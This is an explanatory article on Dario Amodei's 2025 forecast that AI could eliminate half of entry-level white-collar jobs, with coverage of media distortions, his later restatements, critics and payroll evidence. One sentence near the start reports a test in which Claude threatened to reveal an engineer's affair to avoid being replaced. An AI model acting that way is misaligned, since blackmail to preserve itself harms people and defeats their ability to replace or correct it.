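# Dario Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs

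## What Amodei said in May 2025 and how the numbers were reported

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, an AI model that can summarize documents, write reports and program computers. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The rate at the time was 4.2%. He gave the warning in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which the news site published on 28 May under the title "A white-collar bloodbath". Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) described the warning spreading through pro-Trump media the same day. News outlets were still running headlines about it in late 2026, in versions that differ a good deal from the original.

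Amodei was 42 and had been vice president of research at OpenAI before starting Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, called it a $60 billion company that week. Anthropic had released Claude 4 a week earlier and had disclosed that the model resorted to blackmail in one test. After reading emails suggesting that an engineer would soon replace it, Claude threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Amodei talked to Axios after a day onstage promoting the same model's capabilities. He acknowledged the contradiction and called it "a very strange set of dynamics" for a company to tell people to worry about its own technology.

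### His words and the reporters' words

Axios paraphrased Amodei when it reported both numbers. In a single sentence, it wrote that AI "could wipe out half" of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% "in the next one to five years", and it attributed both claims to him with the words "Amodei told us". The terms "bloodbath" and "job apocalypse" are also the reporters' wording.

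There is no good reason to doubt that the forecast is his. CNN (2025) reported in its Nightcap newsletter that he repeated the claim on television the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported that he made the same prediction onstage at Davos the following January. But the meaning of such a short forecast depends heavily on its exact wording. A paraphrase can't show whether he said "could" or "probably will", or whether he offered the unemployment range as a result of the entry-level losses or as a separate estimate.

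Amodei's direct quotations in Axios are mostly about awareness and duty. He said most workers "are unaware that this is about to happen" and AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He expected companies to move from using AI as a helper to having it do the job in "as little as a couple of years or less". The quotation closest to a statistic describes a scenario in which medicine has beaten cancer, annual growth is 10% and the government no longer runs a deficit, but "20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters presented this as one very possible future that he had in mind, but gave no probability for it.

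That 20% may well be where the upper end of the 10–20% range comes from, but it is a different measure from the unemployment rate, which is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. The unemployment rate leaves out retirees, full-time students, people at home with children, and anyone who has given up looking. About 40% of Americans aged 16 and over had no job in May 2025, most of them for reasons like these. Taken literally, a country where only 20% of people lack jobs would have far more of its population at work than the United States does. Amodei presumably meant 20% of the people who want to work. Even so, the quotation can't serve as a forecast of the official rate, because displaced workers who stop searching still have no job but are no longer counted as unemployed.

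### The CNN interview

On 29 May Amodei spoke to CNN's Anderson Cooper. Duffy's *Why this leading AI CEO is warning* took both figures from the previous day's interview and noted that 20% unemployment would be a fivefold rise in the US rate in a few years. Amodei's own remarks to Cooper were more general. He said AI was "starting to get better than humans at almost all intellectual tasks", including his own, and that he was raising the alarm because other AI leaders "haven't as much".

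Maruf, in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, reported that the work Amodei had in mind included summarizing a document, analyzing a set of sources and turning them into a report, and writing computer code. Amodei said AI was "as good as a smart college student" at these tasks. He was less specific about timing than the printed forecast was, and Maruf reported that he had no exact date for when these jobs would become obsolete.

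His evidence was a trend in how people use Claude. About 60% of use was augmentation, in which a person does the work with the AI's help, and 40% was automation, in which the AI does the task itself. The automated share was growing, and Amodei said, "We can see where the trend is going." Anthropic publishes data of this kind as the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the work tasks people bring to Claude. These figures cover only one company's product and don't measure how many employers have cut junior jobs as a result.

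Some listeners suspected from the start that the warning was a sales pitch. CNN's Nightcap writer compared Amodei to a soda executive announcing that soda technology had become good enough to ruin the world economy. The futurist Tracey Follows told Duffy that the warning was partly truth-telling and partly reputation management, since Anthropic could say it had warned people if unemployment reached 20%. Amodei had heard the charge of hype before, and he answered that skeptics should ask themselves, "what if they're right?"

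### What the forecast leaves open

An entry-level white-collar job is, roughly, a junior office or professional post, such as first-year analyst, paralegal or junior programmer. Amodei gave no statistical definition, and official US employment figures sort jobs by occupation and industry, not rank, so researchers have to use proxies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of payroll records, cites his warning at the start. It looks at workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high exposure to AI, meaning that AI can do much of the work or that people already use it for much of the work. This is a sensible proxy, though it misses 35-year-olds who have just changed careers and includes some 25-year-olds who are no longer junior.

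It is also unclear what counts as "wiping out" a job. In the sequence Axios sketched, employers first stop opening new jobs, then stop filling the ones people leave, and only after that replace the workers they have, so the layoffs many readers will picture come last. The first two steps put nobody out of work but hurt people who were about to be hired, and a graduate who responds by going back to school never enters the unemployment figures. Half the jobs could disappear this way with a smaller rise in the official unemployment rate than the same number of layoffs would cause.

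Amodei said "could" without giving a probability, so the printed sentence is consistent with either a 10% or a 90% chance of the outcome. If unemployment is 5% in 2030, that will count heavily against a 90% estimate but barely against a 10% one.

The time frame is the clearest part of the forecast, but it can still be read two ways. "In the next one to five years", which runs to May 2030, might describe when the job losses are complete or when they become visible. In a later Fox News interview, Amodei said he would not be surprised if, between one and five years out, "we started to see big effects here". On that reading, the big effects could just be starting in 2030, which makes the forecast much weaker and harder to disprove.

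### How the two figures relate

Amodei's forecast includes one figure for job losses and another for unemployment, and a rough calculation shows how far apart they are. In May 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 170.5 million people in the US labor force, of whom about 163.3 million had jobs and 7.2 million were unemployed, a rate of 4.2%.

Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, make up about 62% of US employment in Anthropic's own economic model, or roughly 101 million jobs. Suppose that a fifth of those are entry-level. This share is an assumption for the sake of the example, since no official figure exists. It gives a pool of about 20 million jobs, and losing half of it means 10.1 million people out of work. If none of them finds another job and all of them keep looking, the unemployment rate becomes

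(7.2 + 10.1) / 170.5 ≈ 10%

That is a rise of about six points, which would bring unemployment only just to the bottom of Amodei's range, even with assumptions that push the rate up. If half of the displaced people found other work, unemployment would be about 7%.

At 20% unemployment, the top of the range, about 34 million people would be out of work, roughly 27 million more than in May 2025. The entire entry-level pool is 20 million, so unemployment would stay below 20% even if AI took every one of those jobs. For the loss of half the entry-level jobs to produce 20% unemployment by itself, more than half of all cognitive jobs would have to count as entry-level, rather than the assumed one-fifth.

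So reaching the second figure would require job losses well beyond the first, among experienced staff, in other kinds of work, or through a general slump as people without wages stop spending. Treating the forecast as a single claim about junior office workers leaves out these losses, which are the larger part of it. The original Axios article allows for them. It described job losses across white-collar professions, "especially entry-level gigs", and elsewhere mentioned "tens of millions of jobs", which fits the upper figure much better than the lower one.

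### How the claim changed in retelling

Many retellings treated it that way from the first day. The printed sentence joins its two figures with "and", but Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, made the first the cause of the second, writing that the job losses could "cause unemployment to spike to between 10% and 20%". He also shortened "one to five years" to "within five years" and joined two separate quotations with an ellipsis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite his article, so the shortened window passed from a news rewrite into the economics literature. The change is small, since the outer limit is the same, but it shows that few people went back to the interview.

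Other reports changed the forecast more. On 29 May, SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) replaced "could" with "set to", and the headline of *Anthropic CEO* (Shein, 2025) used "Will Soon Take Nearly Half". CNN (2025) doubled the forecast by titling a clip of the Cooper interview with the claim that AI could wipe out "all white collar entry level jobs". By August, Fortune (2025) was describing Amodei as "famously predicting it would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs". Omitting "entry-level" raises the forecast from 10 million jobs to 50 million, on the same assumption that one-fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level. In April 2026, MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026) wrote that the jobs "will be eliminated", so the economist Daron Acemoglu appeared to be answering a firmer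 claim than Amodei had made.

Some coverage also changed the unemployment figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI job disruption could lead to 20% unemployment in 5 years* gave only the top of the range. Gallatin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Threatens White-Collar Jobs*, wrote of "a 10-20% spike" in the unemployment rate, which describes the size of the increase rather than the resulting rate. A 10–20% increase from 4.2% would bring the rate to about 5%.

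At least one report also presented a paraphrase as a quotation. In the Fox News interview, Amodei hedged nearly every claim. He said he worried that junior work in finance, consulting and tech would be "first augmented, but before long replaced by AI systems", and added that "it's hard to predict the future". Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*, a syndicated story of 20 April 2026, quotes him as telling Fox that "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems". A month later, the news agency ANI distributed a fuller account that kept the hedges, and two outlets ran it under headlines that differed in certainty. One was ANI's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Will Replace Entry-Level Jobs, Trigger Employment Crisis* (2026), and the other was Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Dario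 Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, attributes "bloodbath" to Amodei, although the Axios reporters chose the word.

In autumn 2026, news articles repeated the old remarks. On 2 October Mark (2026), in *Recent college graduates just had their worst September since 2014*, put in his headline a supposed quotation in which half of entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals "will be completely wiped out". He took it from a post on X promoting a 47-minute video, and the wording matches nothing in the Axios article, CNN's reports or the Fox remarks. A month later Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, dropped "entry-level" from the headline and dated the Fox interview to 19 May 2026. That date can't be right, because the syndicated story had quoted the interview in April. He opens with the familiar quotations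 about smart college students and summarizing documents. On 25 November Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, led with another phrase from the same interview and added nothing beyond it in the headline or opening.

Repeating the warning this way makes its deadline seem later than it is. Someone who first saw it in November 2026, as a prediction about the next five years, would wait until late 2031 to check it, a year and a half after the original period ends.

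One change made the story less alarming. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet raised US unemployment. In the page title of its article about him (the title shown in browsers and search results), Fortune said he had explained why Anthropic's chief executive "was wrong about a white-collar bloodbath". By November the headline above the article, Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, said only that he had explained "why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet". Editors often word the page title and headline differently from the outset, so this may not have been a correction. The milder version fits the article better, since Lichtenberg concludes that McCrory had not proved Amodei wrong outright.

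The National's change is easier to date. On 22 September 2026 it published a graphic on scenarios from Anthropic's economists, which are separate from Amodei's forecast. At 13:51 UTC the title began *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) and continued "in four years". By 17:28 it had changed to *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?* (Jassem, 2026). The new title restored the condition that the first had left out, though the page's web address still contains the old title.

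## Amodei's argument and how he has restated it

Most people who repeated the forecast left out Amodei's reasoning. The Axios article included only part of it, and he published the rest under his own name eight months later. He argues that AI models are improving quickly at almost every kind of office task, and that companies that now use them as helpers will start handing them whole tasks. He expects employers to then cut back on junior hiring and eventually replace existing staff. In his view, the people who lose out, including those who never get hired, won't be able to move into other work fast enough.

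The unemployment figure depends heavily on that last step, because people who quickly find other work add little to the rate.

### What Axios attributed to Amodei

Axios credited most of the sequence to "Amodei and others", so it is unclear how much of the detail was Amodei's. In this account, AI companies keep improving their models while the government says little and most workers pay no attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders see how much they could save and all act at once. They freeze hiring, leave vacancies unfilled and replace staff. The reporters claim in their own voice that companies will move from augmentation to automation, though they quote Amodei on how soon it will happen.

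The reporters supported the hiring step with an example from their own company, Axios, where managers already had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could get approval to fill it. The article also listed recent layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, but it quoted an explanation that mentioned AI only for CrowdStrike.

The article has very little on why displaced workers would not find new jobs. The reporters acknowledged that past technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed, and said that AI differed in its speed and in the range of jobs it would affect. They did not attribute this to Amodei. The 10–20% figure depended most on the claim that displaced workers would not find new jobs, which was the least supported part of the argument in May 2025.

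### Why AI might differ from earlier technology

Amodei filled the gap on 26 January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay covers many dangers of AI besides job loss. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

Amodei's evidence for rapid improvement is the scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He wrote that in two years models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He thought that within another one to two years AI could be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He added in a footnote that writing all the code is very different from doing a software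 engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, managing systems and deciding what to change in a product.

Some critics had accused Amodei of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed. He agreed that it is a fallacy and used farming to show why. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job, which made the farmers' remaining work more valuable. Eventually machines did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and farming now needs only 1–2% of the workforce.

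Amodei said he would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. One reason is its speed, which leaves workers less time than earlier technologies did to adjust to changes in their jobs and, if those jobs disappear, to find and learn new ones. But Amodei conceded that speed only makes the transition unusually painful and doesn't prevent an eventual recovery. Speed is therefore enough to explain a spike in unemployment, which may be temporary, but not permanent job loss.

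Amodei's argument depends more on the breadth of AI's abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so if AI disrupted only one of these fields, graduates could switch to the other two. If AI disrupts all of them at once, graduates lose those obvious alternatives. Amodei also uses this argument to answer the point that technology has always created new jobs. Farmers could become factory workers because a combine harvester can't operate a factory machine. An AI that matches the general range of human thinking would also be good at the new jobs, which is why he calls it a "general labor substitute for humans". The case for lasting unemployment depends on this claim, because if some large category of work remains that AI does badly, displaced workers can move into it as the farmers did.

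His third reason is that AI seems to be advancing from the lowest levels of ability upward. At Anthropic it went from "a mediocre coder" to a strong one and then a very strong one, and Amodei saw the same progression starting in other white-collar work. The people displaced would then share lower intellectual ability rather than a particular skill, and retraining wouldn't help them much. He feared they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

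This fits the forecast less well than it seems to. First-year law associates lack experience, but law firms don't generally hire people of low ability. If AI displaced workers strictly from lowest intellectual ability to highest, it would reach some older employees before many of the junior staff Amodei was warning about.

Finally, Amodei expects AI developers to close the gaps that new machines usually leave for people. Suppose a machine makes widgets but somebody has to load the raw material, and loading takes 1% of the effort of making the widgets by hand. The same workers can load enough for 100 times as many widgets, and all keep their jobs. With AI, developers measure each model's weaknesses, collect examples and train the next model on them. Image generators once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this was a permanent limitation, but developers fixed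 it. This example is good evidence about technical flaws but weaker evidence about work that people keep for other reasons, such as a law requiring a licensed professional to sign a document, or a client who wants someone to hold responsible.

### His replies to other objections

Amodei agreed that many companies adopt new technology slowly, and said this was why he allowed up to five years for the disruption when he expected sufficiently capable AI much sooner. He also expected startups to help older companies adopt AI or take their customers. Axios didn't describe the job losses that could follow if startups take those customers. An employer that never replaces anyone with AI can still go out of business because a rival needs far fewer staff.

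Amodei doubted that physical work would offer a refuge for long, because machines already do much of it and advanced AI could speed up the development of robots. He was less sure about jobs that need a human touch, and said he didn't know how many would survive. He based this partly on the experience of his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy and found Claude's bedside manner better than that of her care providers.

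The most technical objection comes from comparative advantage, a principle behind much of trade economics. Even if AI were better than people at everything, its lead would be much larger at some tasks than at others, so it would make sense to use AI for those tasks and leave people the rest. Amodei replied that if AI were thousands of times more productive, even a tiny cost of dealing with people could make it not worth the trouble. He added that human wages might be very low even if people still had something to offer. But a former analyst who takes a job at a third of her old salary still counts as employed, so this part of his argument could prove right while the official unemployment rate stayed well below 10%.

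### What changed by January 2026

Amodei had repeated the forecast several times before he wrote the essay. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper read him both figures and he confirmed them. He said this future could come about if people ignored the problem, a condition he made more explicit than he had in Axios. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would stick with the one to five years he had given in 2025, so the deadline was still 2030.

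In the essay he kept the entry-level figure and the period but gave no unemployment rate. He used the range "10–20%" only for a possible annual rate of economic growth. Instead of saying that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he wrote in one place that it "could displace" them and in others that it disrupts them. Disrupting a job is a weaker claim than wiping it out, because most of a job's duties can change while the same person keeps it.

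Amodei wrote near the start of the essay that nothing in it was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but a footnote on job losses uses "will" where Axios had used "could". He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, and said that some critics had missed the time range and thought he was describing the present.

The looser wording of the Fox News interview that spring made the deadline less clear. If Amodei was counting from the day he spoke, his five years ran to 2031, a year past the original limit. Puri later wrote of "growing numbers" of entry-level workers rather than half, but Puri was retelling the Fox remarks, so the change isn't evidence of a further retreat by Amodei.

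### Automating 90% of a job

Amodei sounded much more optimistic on 5 May 2026, when he was onstage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. Lichtenberg reported that he said if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10%", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Amodei credited recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok.

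The factor of ten follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. If AI does 90% of a task instantly and a person still needs the usual time for the other 10%, the whole task takes a tenth as long. The person's job then depends on there being demand for ten times as much of the work.

Amodei turned to the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Each unit of work needed less coal, which made steam power cheaper, and people used so much more of it that total coal consumption rose. Applied to employment, the idea is that AI could make legal work so cheap that demand grows enough to keep every lawyer busy, or even to require more lawyers.

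A simple calculation shows how much demand would have to grow. Suppose a service employs 100 people, AI takes over 90% of the work at negligible cost, and competition forces the price down to a tenth of its old level. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with a number called the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is constant, a tenfold fall in price multiplies the amount people buy by 10^*e*. Since each unit needs only a tenth of the labor, total labor becomes

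10^*e* × 1/10 = 10^(*e*−1)

times its old level.

| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Amount bought, compared with before | People needed, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316 |

Amodei's remark describes the middle row, where everyone keeps working and produces ten times as much. The Jevons paradox, in the strict sense that total use rises, requires an elasticity above 1. Below 1, the service employs fewer people, and at 0.5 more than two-thirds of its workers lose their jobs. The effect will probably differ between professions. A company is unlikely to order ten audits a year because audits have become cheap, but it might well commission ten times as much software.

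The calculation also rests on the optimistic assumption that customers get the whole saving. If the price only halves and the company keeps the rest as profit, an elasticity of 1 doubles sales, and the service needs 20 people instead of 100, or 28 if the elasticity is 1.5.

It also matters which tenth of the work is left for people. Lichtenberg pointed out that greater demand for legal services could benefit the partners of a large firm while first-year associates lose their document review work. In that case entry-level jobs could disappear while total employment held up, and Amodei's figure for entry-level losses could prove right without the rise in unemployment he predicted.

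Lichtenberg presented the remark as a change of narrative, and suggested that Amodei had either updated his view or found it politically useful to sound more optimistic. The change is smaller than it looks, because Amodei had made the same point in January, with the same 90% and the same factor of ten, as the middle stage of his history of farming. He claimed that AI would pass through this stage quickly, because developers would train new models on whatever work people still did. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same formula gives ten times the original workforce at 99% automation but no workers at 100%, however much people buy. Employment in a profession could therefore keep growing until shortly before it collapsed, so a hiring boom would not by itself show that Amodei was wrong.

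Onstage, he also cautioned that AI was moving faster than previous technologies and that straining the economy more than usual could produce "this big disruption". He said companies could choose between doing the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the resources they had. Lichtenberg quoted no new job-loss figure or deadline from the event.

虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026), a Chinese account of a newly released interview, appeared eleven days later. It reported his warning that society would face rapid economic growth and high unemployment together for the first time. He had recorded the interview in January, so the warning predates his optimistic remarks. The article's list of key points gives no unemployment rate.

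### Lasting job loss and slower deployment

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite all efforts to prevent it. He gave no job-loss figure, unemployment rate or deadline. He rejected the label "prophet of doom" and said he had given his warnings so that governments and companies would have time to respond.

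The new wording is less definite about probability and timing, but it describes longer-lasting job loss. Unemployment of 15% for two years, followed by a full recovery, would satisfy the May 2025 forecast but not count as enduring job loss. A slow, permanent decline in the demand for workers might never produce a spike in unemployment, particularly if many people retired early or stopped looking for jobs.

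Amodei gave two explanations for why the losses might last. In the main text, he said lasting losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI broadly replicates human thinking. In a footnote, he referred back to the January essay and said the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. The first explanation is stronger, because he had already conceded in January that speed alone wouldn't stop the labor market from recovering. For pace to cause permanent losses, AI would have to keep taking over new kinds of work faster than people could learn them.

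By autumn Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down, mainly for safety reasons. He said "We need to slow down" in a September interview with CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). According to 杨's *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (2026), he announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend).

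In early December, Amodei brought jobs into the discussion of pausing AI development. He wrote on X on 6 December that the US industry should not pause development by itself. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he thought the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low" but said "we should try". 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) reported him as saying that deployment, the use of existing models, might need to slow down because of the risk to employment. Deployment affects jobs more directly than development, which produces more capable models.

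EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) gave a vaguer version, in which employment risks "could affect" when AI systems are introduced in the United States. That might mean companies should hold back, or only that public concern about jobs will force them to. Neither outlet quoted him directly on jobs or reported a new figure or deadline.

On the stronger reading, Amodei had changed his position since May 2025, when he told Axios, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it." That reading would also make his forecast harder to judge. If companies do slow deployment to protect jobs, low unemployment in 2030 could mean either that he was wrong about the danger or that they listened to him.

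## The case against the forecast and the labor market since

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been one of Amodei's bluntest critics. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reported that he called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and said that chief executives who make such claims suffer from a "God complex". He also complained that they were making it harder for the industry to hire. Like many people who retold the forecast, Huang was attacking a broader claim than Amodei's, which covered only entry-level white-collar jobs.

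Others call the warning marketing. A company that says its product can replace a first-year analyst is also telling employers how much they could save by buying it. Amodei's answer in 2025, "what if they're right?", didn't address his motives. He addressed them in June 2026, when he told Bloomberg that he discusses remedies in every interview and that social media had reduced him to "three second clips". In the essay where he denied being a "prophet of doom", he also wrote that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with their existing staff, not only cut costs. He didn't withdraw his numbers, though. The News International reported an ABC News interview in which he again spoke of 10–20% unemployment, a figure he had left out of his January essay.

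The charge may be partly true, but it is weak evidence about jobs. Huang has a commercial interest too, since his chips will probably sell better if the public isn't afraid of AI. Anthropic has also published research by its own economists that contains some of the best evidence for Amodei's critics.

### Jobs and tasks

Huang's more substantial complaint is that Amodei and others are "conflating jobs with tasks". A job is a bundle of tasks, and an AI that can do some of them leaves the worker with the rest. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, used company data to make a similar argument in his July 2026 essay. As Lichtenberg reported, McCrory called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder. He found no occupation in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalog of jobs and their duties, in which Claude handles every task.

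凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, lists coordinating people, meeting them face to face and dealing with the physical world among the tasks that remain for people. It also gives McCrory's example from programming. Companies that brought in coding agents produced 10 to 20 times as many lines of code as before but released only 30% more software, and app use did not rise. Testing, design and product decisions still depended on people, which slowed the rest of the process.

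Amodei accepts that AI leaves gaps today, but he expects developers to close them. Even if they don't, and every job keeps some human tasks, employers will need fewer people unless demand for the work grows enough to make up the difference. McCrory also found that the premium on plain coding might be shrinking while planning, judgment and catching errors were becoming more valuable. Employers usually give those tasks to experienced staff, so his finding is less reassuring for juniors than for their managers.

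### Slow adoption and new work

Many economists object that companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, and that displaced workers find other jobs in the meantime. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, makes this case from a review of research up to July 2026. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, and her two coauthors point out that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns didn't appear until the late 1990s, after companies had bought software, retrained people and changed how they worked. Earlier technologies also destroyed some occupations while creating others, and total employment grew.

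The same review describes AI adoption as fast but shallow. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of US firms use AI, and only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Another study found that firms adopting AI increased employment by 10% over the following two years, although firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt it.

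Amodei replies that he allowed up to five years because adoption could be slow. This is reasonable, but it means that slow adoption can't count against his forecast until late in the period. He also argues that a general labor substitute could do any new jobs as well. That argument is a prediction about future models, and hiring data from 2026 offer little evidence for or against it.

### How fast AI has advanced

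Amodei's assumption about the technology has held up well. AI was already improving quickly before his forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite software engineering tests on which its scores rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge, wrote that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies.

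McCrory estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% in 2024 and again in 2025, 凤凰网 reported, yet unemployment barely moved. This is some evidence that AI's capabilities affect whom employers keep less, or at least more slowly, than a simple version of Amodei's argument implies. If AI had stalled, we could learn little from stable unemployment about how capable AI affects jobs.

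### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that employers are already cutting back on juniors is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026. They use records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They match job titles to occupations, sort the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and track employment in each group, by age, from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

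Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

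By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the study were calculated differently, so comparing the headline figures overstates the increase. If the gap kept widening by four points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% in May 2030. The researchers make no such projection, and a gap relative to other young workers isn't the same as a loss of half of all entry-level jobs. Still, the gap would have to widen faster to come close to Amodei's figure.

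The gap came from hiring, which fits the start of the sequence in Axios, where employers stop hiring before they lay anyone off. Departures among young workers fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. The declines are steepest where people use Claude for automation. When an occupation's automated use is one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between a typical occupation and a fairly high one), employment growth for the youngest workers is about 10 points lower. There is no such pattern for augmentation, and workers over 40 have done slightly better where it is common.

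### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates are the more likely cause. They found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. By the time OpenAI first offered a business version in August 2023, nearly half of the employment decline that the first Stanford paper showed for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened.

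They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like one aimed at junior workers, because it automatically shrinks the youngest age group. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it hires and fires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds age out of the 22–25 group and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

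Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But they conceded part of the point about timing. When they controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline became notable only in 2024, so other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. The later date fits an AI explanation better, because by 2024 the models were much more capable and more companies were using them. However, it comes from firm-level estimates that are less stable than the rest of their work, and in August they reported that these estimates had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

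The August revision also tests several rival explanations. This table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, in firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

| What the researchers adjust for | Employment growth in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
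| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, although the measure comes from data before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Adjusting for education cuts the gap in half. This may be because something else hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The data can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

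The more serious doubt is whether the ADP firms represent the country. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed jobs in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They describe their results as patterns, not proof that AI caused anything.

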